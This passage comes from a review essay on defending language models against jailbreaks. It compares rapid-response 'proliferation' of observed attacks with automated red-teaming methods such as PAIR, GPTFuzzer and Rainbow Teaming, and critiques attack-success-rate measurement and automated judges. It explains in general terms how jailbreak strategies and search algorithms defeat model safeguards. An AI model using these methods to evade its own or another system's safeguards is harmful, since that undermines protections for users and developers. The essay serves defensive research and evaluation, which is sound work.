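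The regex defence also reduced the in-distribution ASR by a factor of more than 15 after one example. Both it and the embedding classifier did considerably worse on the altered forms. This is unsurprising for the regex defence, since a new code or a few misspellings can change the characters it matches. The performance of the fine-tuned guard and the few-shot guard dropped less, and the defence prompt sometimes did better on the altered forms than on the ordinary ones.

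Peng and colleagues chose the variants in advance. An attacker who could test messages on the updated guard and revise the ones that failed might succeed more often, as Samvelyan and colleagues' new search did against their retrained Llama 2. Peng and colleagues also warn that attackers who learn how a rapid-response system works may be able to design strategies to evade it.

### The cost to harmless users

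All five defences refused more harmless WildChat messages than the original system. The increase was very small for the fine-tuned guard, partly because Peng and colleagues had reset its threshold to keep refusals constant on the training data. They also note that Llama Guard 2 had probably never been trained on WildChat, so the fine-tuning may have adapted it to WildChat as well as to jailbreaks. They used a filtered version of WildChat, so the test provides little evidence about how the defences handle harmless questions that sound dangerous.

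Huang and colleagues later fine-tuned Llama Guard 4, a larger and newer guard, on variants of three of the six strategies and tested it on a wider range of messages. It wrongly flagged between 0.8% and 3.2% of messages across four harmless collections. One of these, XSTest, contains harmless questions worded to look dangerous, so the low error rates do not depend only on easy messages.

Their experiment doesn't test the claim about learning from one example, since they used 300 observed jailbreaks per strategy and only about three variants of each. They also trained until the guard correctly classified at least 90% of held-out jailbreaks for every strategy, so that accuracy isn't an independent result. They mainly studied how attackers could corrupt the training data through the observed jailbreaks, which is a practical concern because Anthropic uses rapid response in its own safeguards.

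### What the variants add

Peng and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning a guard on the observed jailbreaks alone works nearly as well as using variants. They gave the defences one jailbreak per strategy and changed the number of variants. To keep the amount of training equal, they repeated the available data until every training set was the same size. With no variants, the guard saw the same few jailbreaks over and over.

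Averaged over the two tests, the guard's ASR was 12% after fine-tuning on the repeated jailbreaks and about 1.3% after fine-tuning with variants from the full 1,000 attempts per strategy, a reduction by a factor of about nine. Since the amount of training was the same, the improvement must have come from what the variants contained.

A likely explanation is that a guard trained on a thousand copies of one jailbreak can succeed by learning its subject or exact wording. If the subject keeps changing while the trick stays the same, the trick is the most useful thing to learn. The variants changed both the behaviour and the wording, so the experiment doesn't separate their effects.

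The other defences gained less from variants. They roughly halved the attack success rate against the regex and embedding defences. Without variants, the defence prompt did better than regex and guard fine-tuning, but adding variants barely improved it, and it then did worse than the fine-tuned guard.

Peng and colleagues also compared attacker models with between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The ASR against the fine-tuned guard was about 40% lower with the strongest attacker model than with the weakest, but it did not fall steadily as the models improved. The other defences hardly benefited. Peng and colleagues suggest that a stronger model's safety training may make it harder to use. They add that the results may also depend on how diverse the variants are and how similar the model writing them is to the one that generated the benchmark's attacks. On these results, a developer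 with a limited budget should generate more variants before paying for a larger attacker model.

### Learning without generated variants

Later systems also respond quickly to new attacks, but their defences learn differently. Yang and colleagues' guard, based on the 137-million-parameter GPT-2, flags messages that look unlike its training data and then trains on those messages rather than on generated variants. It typically reached its best blocking rate after two updates, although one type of attack took 38. Generating variants may therefore be unnecessary when real attacks are plentiful.

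This system depends on new attacks looking unusual. In *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested it on threats from a commercial guard's traffic. The system flagged only 20% to 60% of the messages in four cases. In two others, which involved misinformation in ordinary language, it flagged nothing and never adapted.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, defended models without retraining them. Their system keeps a library of harmful requests with safe replies. When a message arrives, it finds the most similar entries and shows them to the target model as examples. After they added 100 examples of each new attack, the average attack success rate across three open models fell from 58.3% to 9.7% for ReNeLLM, from 53.4% to 20.4% for Skeleton Key, and from 13.3% to zero for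 a translation attack.

Chen and colleagues argue that frequent fine-tuning is expensive and can make a model lose earlier abilities. This objection is weaker for fine-tuning a guard, which leaves the target model unchanged. Retrieval also slows the system. In their measurements, finding and reading four examples raised the time for a set of test questions from 48.9 to 81.4 seconds.

*GuardrailAgent* (2026) describes a guard that regularly searches for new jailbreak research and summarises each strategy for later use, so it can collect strategies before they are used against its own users. This resembles the first half of proliferation, but the guard stores the summary instead of using it to write many variants of the attack.

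### Proliferation in a commercial guard

The most complete extension of proliferation is the one Ming and colleagues built for Sangfor, a Chinese security company. Sangfor has used it since April 2026 as the main way to update its 1.7-billion-parameter guard model.

When the company's security team confirms a new jailbreak technique, it supplies a description and at least 30 examples. A language model turns these into rewriting rules. For requests disguised in classical Chinese, the rules cover old vocabulary, particles and sentence order. The program then applies the rules to plain requests from a collection covering ten kinds of harm.

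It also applies the rules to harmless requests, which solves a problem with the original procedure. In Peng and colleagues' training data, the jailbreaks used the trick and the harmless examples were ordinary messages. The Sangfor guard is trained on harmful and harmless messages that use the same trick, so it has to classify them by what they request. This reduced the share of harmless role-play messages the guard flagged from 67% to under 2%, while the share of harmful ones it caught rose from 97% to 98%.

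The program generates about 4,000 examples per threat. A judge checks that each is correctly labelled harmful or harmless, but Ming and colleagues don't describe testing whether the harmful ones would succeed against a target model. The current guard then classifies every example several times. The program keeps all the examples on which the guard makes mistakes or seems unsure, and only some of the rest. It then trains a new guard from the base model on the examples kept from all rounds, so that training on one threat doesn't undo the training from earlier rounds.

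An update takes 16 to 24 hours, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours when people did most of the work. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats. It failed twice on an attack in a language with little training data, because the models that wrote the examples were weak in that language. Proliferation can work only with strategies that the attacker model can imitate. These results come from the company's own product, but the guard also did well on attacks that Ming and colleagues recreated from three published methods, without having trained on them.

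### A strategy from a new family

RapidResponseBench trains each defence on examples of all six strategies and then tests it on new variants of the same six. The results support Peng and colleagues' claim that a defence can learn to block a class of attacks from one example, but they don't show that it will block a class that was absent from its training.

Some of the altered forms may also be more familiar than they look. The altered PAIR attack adds misspellings, translated words and stray characters, but the ordinary ReNeLLM attack uses all of these too, so the defence's training may have included them. The altered Crescendo attack encodes its messages, and the defence's training had already included coded messages from the Cipher attack. Using more examples in a many-shot attack is hardly new.

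A stricter test would leave one strategy out of the training data and then attack with it. Chen and colleagues did something similar by giving their target models examples of refusals. Against Skeleton Key, examples based on ReNeLLM reduced the average ASR from 53.4% to 42.5%, and generic examples reduced it to 40.6%. Examples based on one strategy therefore protected the models against the other no better than generic examples did, although fine-tuning a guard might work differently.

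The Sangfor guard provides more direct evidence, because Ming and colleagues measured how well it handled threats before it was trained on them. They used the F1 score (out of 100), which combines the share of harmful messages caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Strategy | Before any update | After updates for other threats | After its own update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
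| Mathematical notation | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

The other updates helped somewhat, but most of the improvement came when the guard trained on the strategy itself. The test is harsher than it might seem, because three of the five updates before the one for mathematical notation covered new kinds of harmful content and only two covered other jailbreak strategies.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026), a different kind of defence, had much better results. It adjusts selected attention heads in the target model, which pass information between words. After training on plain harmful requests, with no jailbreaks, it rejected 96.4% of attacks on average. It rejected 98.3% when the only jailbreaks in the training data were human-written, and 97.2% when they were machine-optimised. Training on all three kinds of data gave 96.6%, so adding more kinds brought no clear benefit.

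The defence also refused 10% to 11% of harmless requests in a test of over-refusal, and some of its success may come from this general caution. Still, a defence evidently doesn't always need examples from a family of attacks to resist it. Llama Guard had also learned from plainly worded harmful requests, yet it blocked only 12% of encoded ones in Yang and colleagues' test. The difference may arise because *AttentionSwitch* works inside the target model, which has to understand a disguised request to answer it, while a separate guard may fail to decode the request.

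## How discovery and variation differ, and the cases in between

Peng and colleagues distinguish automated red-teaming, which "looks to generate novel, diverse jailbreaks", from jailbreak proliferation, which looks for variants that resemble an existing jailbreak. They add that these variants derive from observed attacks.

The sentence describes aims, and programs with different aims can work in much the same way. One attack can also resemble another without descending from it, since two readers who have never met may both think of asking the publisher's chatbot to play the retired detective. An attack can also descend from another without closely resembling it. Most prompts in a finished Rainbow Teaming archive descend from earlier prompts, but the program discards rewrites that are too similar to their parents. Proliferation requires both resemblance and descent, whereas automated red-teaming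 often uses descent but requires neither.

### The two methods side by side

| | Automated red-teaming | Jailbreak proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Starting material | An instruction, a list of harms or some old attacks | At least one jailbreak that has worked |
| What varies | Wording, and usually the strategy, the behaviour or both | Wording and behaviour |
| What stays fixed | Nothing, or the behaviour | The strategy |
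| Rule about similarity | Attacks should differ from each other or from earlier ones | Attacks should stay close to the observed one |
| Target model and judge | Needed to find out which attacks work | Needed to notice the original jailbreak, optional afterwards |
| Timing | Usually before release | After an attack on the released model |
| Success | The target model fails in a way its developer didn't know about | The updated defence blocks other attacks of the same class |
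| Typical failure | Hundreds of copies of one trick | Variants that lose the trick or the harmful request |

Some of these rows describe practices that a developer could change. For example, a developer could proliferate a jailbreak that its own red team found a month before release, or test every variant on the target model. The starting material doesn't cleanly distinguish the methods either. Samvelyan and colleagues generated their first prompts from scratch in the safety experiments, but their algorithm can load them from an existing dataset.

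The last two rows matter more. Perez and colleagues' repetitive questions about being invisible were disappointing as a search for Gopher's weaknesses, but they would have been quite useful as a set of variants, since a guard could have learned from them to recognise the same question in many wordings. A proliferation run that drifts into new tricks gives the guard poor examples of the observed attack, although a red team might welcome those tricks.

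### Two ways to rewrite an attack

Rainbow Teaming and proliferation both prompt a language model with an existing attack to generate a new one. Rainbow Teaming discards the new attack if it copies too much of the original's wording. Peng and colleagues instead told their attacker model to keep the strategy and structure of the observed jailbreak.

The two methods differ most sharply here, but their rules aren't exact opposites. Rainbow Teaming compares wording, while proliferation mainly preserves strategy. A message that uses mostly new words to ask the retired detective for the novel's last line would satisfy both rules. The rules conflict over variants that copy a long preamble and change only the final request. Proliferation keeps those variants, while Rainbow Teaming would discard many of them.

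Some steps of Rainbow Teaming are small-scale proliferation. Each rewrite is for a different cell from its parent's. Of the other 99 cells, 9 have the parent's attack style and differ only in the kind of harm, so a rewrite for one of them keeps the named strategy and changes the behaviour, as proliferation does. This would happen in one rewrite out of 11 if the program drew cells evenly, but it favours cells with low scores, so the share varies during a run.

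Peng and colleagues, however, generated every variant directly from an observed jailbreak, whereas in Rainbow Teaming a new prompt that wins its cell can become the parent of others. If each rewrite kept a random 80% of its parent's features, a prompt ten generations later would keep about 11% of the original's features. A direct variant would keep 80%, however many variants were made. Repeated small changes can therefore produce an attack that is unrecognisable as a descendant of the first.

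### New to whom?

An attack is new to the defender if the developer and its guard have no record of it. It is new to the target model if the model's training included nothing like it, and new to the world if nobody has used or published it before.

Suppose the publisher built its chatbot on an AI company's model. The retired detective surprises the publisher, so the attack is new to the defender. But the AI company may have trained its model against role play for years, in which case the attack is not new to the target and is less likely to work. The attack is also not new to the world. A trick that every security researcher knows can still be new to a model if the developer left that trick out of the safety training.

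A claim that a jailbreak is new should also specify what is new about it. Most of the thousand messages that a proliferation run produces have wording that nobody has ever typed, but so does nearly anything a language model writes at length. If discovery means more than new wording, it must mean finding a new strategy or a new fact about what the target model will do.

An attack's novelty to the defender matters for updating a guard. Novelty to the target model helps an attack succeed, though tricks that were included in the model's training can also work. Novelty to the world matters for scientific credit but is very hard to establish, because many attackers keep their methods private. The outside reports that OpenAI consulted about its browser attacker cover far fewer attacks than are known worldwide. When two groups independently find the same attack, as happened with GPT-Red's imitation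 of its target's reasoning, both have discovered it, even if one finished later.

### Similar test cases, fixed styles and ineffective samples

One of the first automated red-teaming systems included something very like proliferation. In their few-shot method, Perez and colleagues used questions that had already caused failures "to generate similar test cases". They wanted more failures of the kinds they had found so that they could analyse them on a large scale.

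The new questions differ from the five examples in the attacker model's prompt. They need not keep any one example's strategy, and the five may not share one. The few-shot questions were nearly as varied as the zero-shot ones, so the method varied known failures without concentrating on one. The examples also came from the program's own search, whereas in proliferation the first example comes from an attacker.

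Rainbow Teaming raises a different difficulty because people wrote its list of ten attack styles in advance, so no filled cell contains a style that is new to the defender. The program can still discover, for example, that a particular model will help with fraud when somebody asks in a particular style. Peng and colleagues' phrase about novel attacks is therefore a little too narrow, since a red team can make a discovery by using an old attack to find a failure that the developer didn't know about.

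Beutel and colleagues' system uses both rules about similarity, first rewarding closeness to a sample attack and then distance from earlier attempts. Proliferation also stays close to an example, but that example is an attack that worked, and the aim is for a defence to learn what made it work. Beutel and colleagues expected their samples to fail, so when an attack close to a sample succeeds, the success is new. The later attacks only have to differ from a short sequence of attempts on the same goal, so an attacker could earn the full reward for difference by going through a list of well-known tricks.

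### PAIR

PAIR searches for a way to elicit a fixed behaviour. Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, designed it for attackers who can send messages to a model but can't see inside it. After each failed attempt, the attacker model receives the target's reply and the judge's verdict, assesses what went wrong and tries again. The attacker keeps the whole exchange in its context, while the target receives each prompt in a new conversation. The program stops at the first success.

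Chao and colleagues ran 30 of these searches in parallel for each behaviour, with at most three attempts in each. This allowed up to 90 queries per behaviour, but no prompt was revised more than twice. They found that many short searches worked better than a few long ones, so much of PAIR's success comes from trying many openings.

With Mixtral 8x7B, an open model, as the attacker, PAIR succeeded on 88% of the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours against Vicuna 13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 48% against GPT-4, 4% against Llama 2-chat 7B and none against Claude 2.1. The targets were current models in 2023 and early 2024. Successful searches took an average of 10 queries for Vicuna and about 24 for GPT-4. An earlier method that needs access to the target's internals used around 256,000 queries per behaviour and succeeded on 56% of behaviours against Vicuna.

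Chao and colleagues wrote three sets of instructions for PAIR's attacker model, built around logical argument, appeals to authority and role play, which are categories they took from earlier research. PAIR uses these known strategies to produce a wording that works for one behaviour on one target and is new relative to the attempts that failed just before it. Ten popular human-written templates succeeded on an average of only 3% of behaviours against GPT-4, which suggests that familiar strategies become much more effective when a program fits them to the request and the target. Part of the difference is due to PAIR having up to 90 tries per behaviour, while each template had one.

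PAIR searches for a trick that elicits a given behaviour, whereas proliferation applies a given trick to other behaviours. The two can also be used in sequence. In Peng and colleagues' benchmark, PAIR supplies some of the observed jailbreaks from which the defender generates variants. PAIR is now a standard test as well, and *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* (2026) still used it as one of four attacks for evaluating a defence. Defenders have known its general approach for years, but each run can still find a prompt that their model has never received.

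### GPTFuzzer

GPTFuzzer is harder to classify because it starts from existing jailbreaks but also searches using feedback from the target model. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2023) adapted it from fuzzing, which tests software by feeding it many altered inputs and watching for crashes. They started with 77 human-written jailbreak templates, each with a scenario and a blank for a forbidden question.

In each round, the program picks a template from its pool and has ChatGPT alter it. There are five kinds of alteration:

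- writing a new scenario in the same style
- combining two templates
- adding text
- shortening the template
- rephrasing it

The program fills the blank in the new template with a question, sends the result to the target model and uses a judge to check whether the reply shows that the attack succeeded. If it did, the program adds the template to the pool and can later use it to generate others.

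Choosing the parent is a compromise between templates that have done well and templates the program has hardly tried. One method that Yu and colleagues tested gives each template the score

score = r̄ + c · √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

where r̄ is its average reward so far, N is the number of rounds, n is how often the program has picked this template and c is a constant. After 100 rounds, take a template with an average reward of 0.6 after 60 picks and another with 0.3 after only 3. With c = 0.1 their scores are 0.64 and 0.45, so the program picks the proven template. With c = 0.5 they are 0.79 and 1.06, and it picks the neglected one.

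This method tended to keep choosing from one successful family of templates. The final version therefore arranges the templates in a family tree and chooses a branch at each level. It sometimes stops early at an older template, and it reduces the reward for successes at the end of long branches. With this version, the five best templates together jailbroke Llama 2-chat 7B on 87% of 100 questions, compared with 81% for the simpler scoring method and 55% for choosing parents at random. The five best human-written templates had succeeded on 47%.

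The starting templates included 47 that had never worked on that model. For 46 questions that had resisted every human-written template, Yu and colleagues tried four selections of starting templates, with up to 500 queries per question:

| Starting templates | Questions broken, out of 46 | Average queries |
|---|---|---|
| All 77 | 43 | 178 |
| The 30 that had worked at least once | 45 | 106 |
| The 5 best | 46 | 22 |
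| The 47 that had never worked | 21 | 359 |

Good seeds made the search much faster, but seed templates that had never worked still led to success on nearly half the questions. Yu and colleagues suggest that Meta may have trained the model against some of these templates, but that the techniques in them still worked after rewriting. They saw something similar with ChatGPT, where an old template failed against an updated version but an altered one worked. In both cases, an old strategy was used in wording that was new to the target. Proliferation is meant to fix this weakness by training a defence to recognise the strategy in other wordings.

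Rewriting alone did not produce strong attacks. For comparison with GPTFuzzer, Yu and colleagues had ChatGPT rewrite the best human-written template five times without feedback from the target. The rewrites did about as well as the human-written templates, succeeding on fewer than 20% of questions on the Llama 2 models. GPTFuzzer's five best templates succeeded on about 80% even on the 70-billion-parameter version, which had not been a target during the search. The comparison can't isolate the effect of feedback, because GPTFuzzer also had more kinds of alteration and could choose its five best templates from a great many. But it does show that a few unselected rewrites are much less effective than the templates found by a successful search. Peng and colleagues' variants were also unselected, but they still made good training data for a guard.

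Peng and colleagues list GPTFuzzer as an example of automated red-teaming, although it has no rule that favours new strategies. A typical software fuzzer keeps an input if it crashes the program or reaches code that no earlier input reached. GPTFuzzer adds a template to its pool only if the template produces a successful attack, which is the equivalent of a crash. It has no equivalent of reaching new code. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that its templates often share expressions and structures, and that finding new patterns of attack remains difficult. GPTFuzzer can show that a model is still vulnerable to old ideas, but judged by whether it discovers new strategies, it belongs closer to proliferation than its place on that list suggests.

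### The Adversarial Déjà Vu hypothesis

*Adversarial Déjà Vu* (Dabas, Huynh and colleagues, 2026) proposes that jailbreaks are "largely recombinations of adversarial skills from previous attacks", where a skill is a component of a strategy. For example, two attacks from different papers may both present a harmful request as academic research but differ in everything else. If most new jailbreaks are recombinations of this kind, searching for unfamiliar strategies may be less important than it seems.

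*Adversarial Déjà Vu* extracted 16,901 skills from 32 attack papers published between November 2022 and November 2024, according to its project page. Many were near-duplicates, so the paper compressed the skills into a dictionary of about 397 primitives, each with a name and a description written by a language model.

Dictionary learning usually represents each item as a list of numbers x and looks for a small set of primitives d₁, d₂ and so on, such that

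x ≈ w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + w₃₉₇d₃₉₇

with nearly all the weights w equal to zero. The method penalises both the error in the approximation and the size of the weights. A heavier penalty on the weights gives simpler descriptions that fit less well. Here a good result means that a few older primitives are enough to describe a skill.

To test the hypothesis, the researchers built the dictionary from attacks that appeared before 15 August 2024 and used it to describe skills from later attacks. The cutoff also helps explain why the project page reports a compression of about 35 times, when reducing 16,901 skills to 397 primitives would be about 43 times. The figures would agree if roughly 13,900 of the skills came from before the cutoff.

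On average, a skill from a later attack needed only five to seven primitives. The researchers also scored how well the dictionary explained these skills. The score rose as they added more of the earlier attacks, then levelled off at about 4.3 to 4.4, presumably out of 5. They interpret this as a sign that new attacks contain less and less that is really new.

Their training method, Adversarial Skill Compositional Training (ASCoT), applies the idea to defence. A language model rewrites a plain harmful request using a combination of primitives, such as a request for code together with a story about an authority figure. The target model then learns from many such combinations how to respond safely. In tests on Llama 3.1 8B and Zephyr 7B, ASCoT made the models' replies to unseen attacks, including multi-turn attacks, less harmful without a large increase in refusals. Their open model did better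 than o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, on most families of attack, at a similar rate of over-refusal.

### From recombination to variation

Dabas and colleagues argue for training on combinations of skills. Someone could take their result further and argue that developers can stop looking for new attacks and simply vary the old ones. That argument needs four premises:

1. Most new jailbreaks recombine skills from earlier ones.
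2. Developers already have nearly all of those skills on record.
3. Varying known attacks will produce the combinations that matter.
4. A defence trained on those combinations will also stop the rest.

The evidence that new jailbreaks recombine old skills depends on how a language model describes those skills. "Pretending to be someone else" covers the retired detective, a forged message from an administrator and a text that imitates the target's own reasoning. At that level, hardly anything has been new since the first role-play jailbreak. With finer descriptions, the same attacks could look very different. A language model that has read about earlier attacks may also use familiar names for an unfamiliar one. And if a skill takes five to seven older primitives to describe, it isn't obvious that the skill is old. A useful test would be to apply the dictionary to persuasion techniques from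 an unrelated source, such as a sales manual. If it explained those almost as well, its success with later jailbreaks would be less impressive.

Published attacks are also a selected sample. Researchers read each other's papers, build on methods that worked and explain the connection to earlier research, all of which makes their attacks look related. Criminals who keep a jailbreak secret don't appear in the sample. The later attacks came at most three and a half months after the cutoff, and researchers had probably begun some of them before it. The test is good evidence that one season's published attacks resembled those of the previous two years, but weaker evidence about attacks in 2026, when many targets are agents that read email and use software.

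The main reason to think that the collection of skills is nearly complete is that the explanation score levelled off. But the score could also have levelled off because the dictionary had reached the limit of what such descriptions can capture, or because the judge seldom gave full marks. New products can also make new skills possible. For example, an attacker can imitate a model's reasoning only if the model produces any.

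Even with a complete dictionary, finding useful combinations could take an enormous search. There are about 80 billion ways to choose 5 primitives from 397. Most are probably useless, and identifying the ones that work requires a target model and a judge, as in automated red-teaming. GPTFuzzer provides some evidence that combining is worthwhile. When Yu and colleagues restricted it to one kind of alteration at a time, combining two templates worked best. The five best results from that version broke 72% of questions, compared with 59% for rephrasing, but all of the versions searched with feedback. Peng and colleagues' procedure deliberately gives the attacker model one jailbreak at a time, so it can't combine skills from two observed attacks. Proliferation is therefore a different operation from recombination, and evidence that recombination works doesn't automatically support it.

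The best reply is that a defence may not need the exact combinations that attackers will use, because a model that learns to recognise skills in many random combinations might also recognise them in others. ASCoT's results support this and are the strongest part of the case. But Dabas and colleagues also report that covering more skills, and not just adding more data, was key to resisting new attacks. If so, further combinations of known skills may not make up for a skill missing from the dictionary, and somebody has to discover that skill. Ming and colleagues' commercial guard had such a gap, since updates for other threats helped it much less with mathematical notation than training on that strategy did. Its earlier updates covered only a few strategies, so broader training might have narrowed the gap. Still, a dictionary could easily describe mathematical notation as one more kind of encoding,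 so a defence may fail to block a new attack even when the attack can be described in old terms.

### Kind or degree

The procedures for discovery and variation differ by degree. A developer could turn proliferation into something close to GPTFuzzer by testing the variants, keeping the successful ones and rewriting them again. Letting the rewrites stray further and change strategy would bring it close to Rainbow Teaming. The shift from variation to discovery would be gradual, partly because nobody can say exactly where one strategy ends and the next begins.

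Discovery and variation answer different kinds of questions. A red team wants to know whether the target model has weaknesses that its developer hasn't noticed, and one working attack can show that it does, even if the attack uses an old strategy. A developer who proliferates a jailbreak already knows about the weakness and wants to know whether the defence has learned the strategy or only the example. Even a variant that would fail against the target model can help train the defence. The publisher could therefore block every version of the retired detective jailbreak and still not know whether its chatbot will name the murderer in Latin.

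## What a success rate from either method can show

If the publisher's chatbot names the murderer once, the publisher knows that it can fail, even if it refuses every later attempt. Chouldechova and colleagues call this use of red-teaming an "existence proof", and their objections to the attack success rate (ASR) don't apply to it. Readers take a quoted rate, however, as an estimate of what other attacks would do. The rate from a red-teaming run estimates how often a particular attacker model, given a set number of tries, gets replies that a particular judge classifies as harmful. Testing variants of one jailbreak gives an estimate of how well a defence resists that family of attacks.

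### What a failed search rules out

Suppose the publisher sends its chatbot 3,000 messages, drawn at random from some source, and the chatbot keeps the secret every time. If each message had an independent chance p of success, the chance of 3,000 failures in a row would be (1 − p)^3000. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) ≈ 3/3000 = 0.1%

After n tries without a success, the 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 tries, the bound is about 0.1%. A higher rate would rarely produce no successes in that many tries, so the publisher can provisionally rule it out. A rate of 0.05% would produce no successes 22% of the time, and the next 3,000 messages from the same source would then have a 78% chance of at least one success.

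The calculation treats every message as a separate trial. If the 3,000 messages were 30 tricks in 100 wordings each, and all the wordings of a trick succeeded or failed together, the publisher would have run only 30 separate trials, and the upper bound would be about 10%. The bound also covers only failures the judge detects.

The bound does not cover an adaptive attacker, because the 0.1% is an average over the messages that the source would produce, and an attacker chooses which messages to send. Suppose the source writes in Latin once in 100,000 messages, and the chatbot names the murderer whenever somebody asks in Latin. A test of 3,000 messages has a 97% chance of containing no Latin, and the true success rate for that source is 0.001%, but a reader who thinks of Latin succeeds on the first try. When an attacker revises each failed message, the messages also become less like the source's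 with every revision. This is why the retrained Llama 2 in Samvelyan and colleagues' experiment could fail on 0.3% of a fixed set of prompts and on 39% of those found by a new search.

Changing the method of attack can matter just as much. For *SoK*, a review of research on jailbreaks, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran 13 attacks on ten models released between 2023 and 2025. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPTFuzzer succeeded 1% of the time and ReNeLLM 79.5%. ReNeLLM never worked on Qwen2.5-Max, but a multi-turn attack called ActorBreaker succeeded on that model 73% of the time. A developer who had tried only the less successful of these attacks on either model would have thought it nearly unbreakable. The average over all 13 attacks was 23% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but this understates the risk because an attacker can use the one that works best.

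### Resistance to one family

A set of variants has a narrower purpose, and good results on one family of attacks don't carry over to the next. When Xu and colleagues put Llama Guard in front of Llama 3 8B, Llama Guard stopped every attack from a method that exploits the model's word probabilities but none from PAIR. An average over several families therefore depends on which families the tester included.

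The result can also overstate how well a guard works if one attacker model wrote both the training and the test data. Suppose the publisher's attacker model begins 90% of its messages to the retired detective by congratulating him on a long career. A guard could learn to detect the congratulations and block 90% of the test messages without having learned anything about retired detectives. A reader who skipped the congratulations would then get through. Setting aside some of the variants for testing doesn't expose the problem, because most of them also begin with congratulations.

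This effect probably contributed to Samvelyan and colleagues' 0.3%, since their test prompts were of this kind. Peng and colleagues partly avoided it by testing their guard on attacks from the original methods instead of further variants. A developer can go further and test on attacks written by people or an unrelated model.

### Unequal tries and harmless requests

Of the 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys that Xu and colleagues reviewed, 20 measured attacks by ASR alone. Readers may therefore be tempted to rank attacks by ASR, even when it was calculated in different ways.

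Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a comparison of two methods against Llama 2-chat 13B, in which Generation Exploitation had an attack success rate of 89% and an older method, GCG, had 31%. For each request, Generation Exploitation collected 392 replies under different settings and picked the most promising one, while GCG collected only one reply. A request with a 1% chance of success per reply has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 replies, so the comparison is weak evidence of which method is better.

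Chouldechova and colleagues then checked how far repetition alone could go. Another research group had tested 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries each, and the best reached 88% against Llama 2-chat 7B. Chouldechova's group sent the same model the plain requests, with no jailbreak, 50 times each at a high sampling temperature, and got at least one harmful reply for 83% of the requests. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point gap may mean nothing. But most of the other jailbreaks had scored below 60% on this model, and a new method should at least do better than repeating the plain request 50 times.

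Some of the 160 supposedly harmful requests in that set were also not clearly harmful, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues compared the ten requests about political activities with OpenAI's usage policy and found that one was clearly prohibited, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. The original study had reported an attack success rate above 80% for this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, but some of those successes were just answers to permissible questions.

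Xu and colleagues proposed measuring an attack's stability as well as its ASR. They generated ten prompts for each of 12 questions and calculated the standard deviation of the results. ReNeLLM had the highest average ASR of the 13 attacks, at 67%, but also the worst stability score, at 0.44 out of a maximum of 0.5 for yes-or-no results. One run of ReNeLLM may therefore not reproduce another. An attack gets a perfect score of 0 whether all ten prompts work or all ten fail, so the stability score makes sense only alongside the ASR.

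### When the judge is wrong

Samvelyan and colleagues checked their judges on 100 prompts and the target's replies. Human readers agreed with each other on 83% of them, with GPT-4 on 81% and with Llama Guard on 78%. With only 100 examples, each figure could be off by seven or eight points, so the differences are too small to rank the judges. Raw percentages also include agreement by chance. Two readers who each called 90% of the replies unsafe at random would still agree on 82% (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Fleiss's kappa corrects for this. Xu and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.84 for people and 0.80 for the best automatic judges.

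Agreement doesn't show whether a judge's errors cancel out or all shift the ASR in the same direction. Xu and colleagues therefore also compared each judge's ASR with the ASR from human labels. A judge made up of several cooperating language models was off by 0.34 percentage points. A single language model that gave yes-or-no verdicts was off by 11.66 points, more than the difference between many published attacks. Llama Guard was off by 8.33 points, but it used one eighteenth as many tokens as the group of models.

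Samvelyan and colleagues' cybersecurity test is an example of errors that all went the same way. They ran Rainbow Teaming on a grid of ten cyberattack tactics and ten prompt lengths, looking for prompts that would get a model to write insecure code or help with an attack. CyberSecEval, an automatic evaluation, classified every prompt in the finished archives as a success. Human experts disagreed:

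| Target model | Automatic score | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-chat 7B | 100% | 94% |
| CodeLlama 7B Instruct | 100% | 92% |
| Llama 2-chat 70B | 100% | 80% |
| CodeLlama 34B Instruct | 100% | 80% |

The automatic score was too high and did not show the difference between the smaller and larger models. One likely reason is that the search had also used a judge based on CyberSecEval's method, so it kept prompts that this kind of judge scored as successful, including any scored that way by mistake. The experts examined only one run, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

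False positives do the most damage when real failures are rare. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relation

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where α is the true rate of harmful replies, TPR is the share of harmful replies that the judge flags, and FPR is the share of harmless replies that it flags by mistake. Take a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2%, which would be good by the standards above, and let it read 10,000 replies:

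| True rate | Harmful replies | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Measured ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 4,500 | 100 | 46.0% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 900 | 180 | 10.8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 9 | 200 | 2.1% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 | 2.0% |

The judge is accurate enough for a weak model. For a well-defended one, it overstates the failure rate by a factor of 21, and only 9 of the 209 replies it flags are harmful. If the developer repaired every remaining weakness, the measured ASR would fall only from 2.1% to 2.0%, and the repair would look useless. A person can check all 209 flagged replies by hand in an afternoon. This check becomes more necessary as models improve, and it takes less work because there are fewer flagged replies to read.

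A judge's mistakes can also differ from one target model to another. Chouldechova and colleagues give the example of two systems that each produce harmful replies half the time. The judge classifies 80% of each system's replies correctly, yet it reports an ASR of 46% for the first and 60% for the second because it makes different kinds of mistakes on them. Two judges often mistook safe replies from Claude 2.1, a 2023 model, for harmful ones because its way of replying safely was unusual, but they rarely made this mistake with other models. Attacks that contain strings of gibberish may also have inflated success rates, since they can confuse the target into rambling replies that a judge mistakes for compliance.

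### Counting tactics

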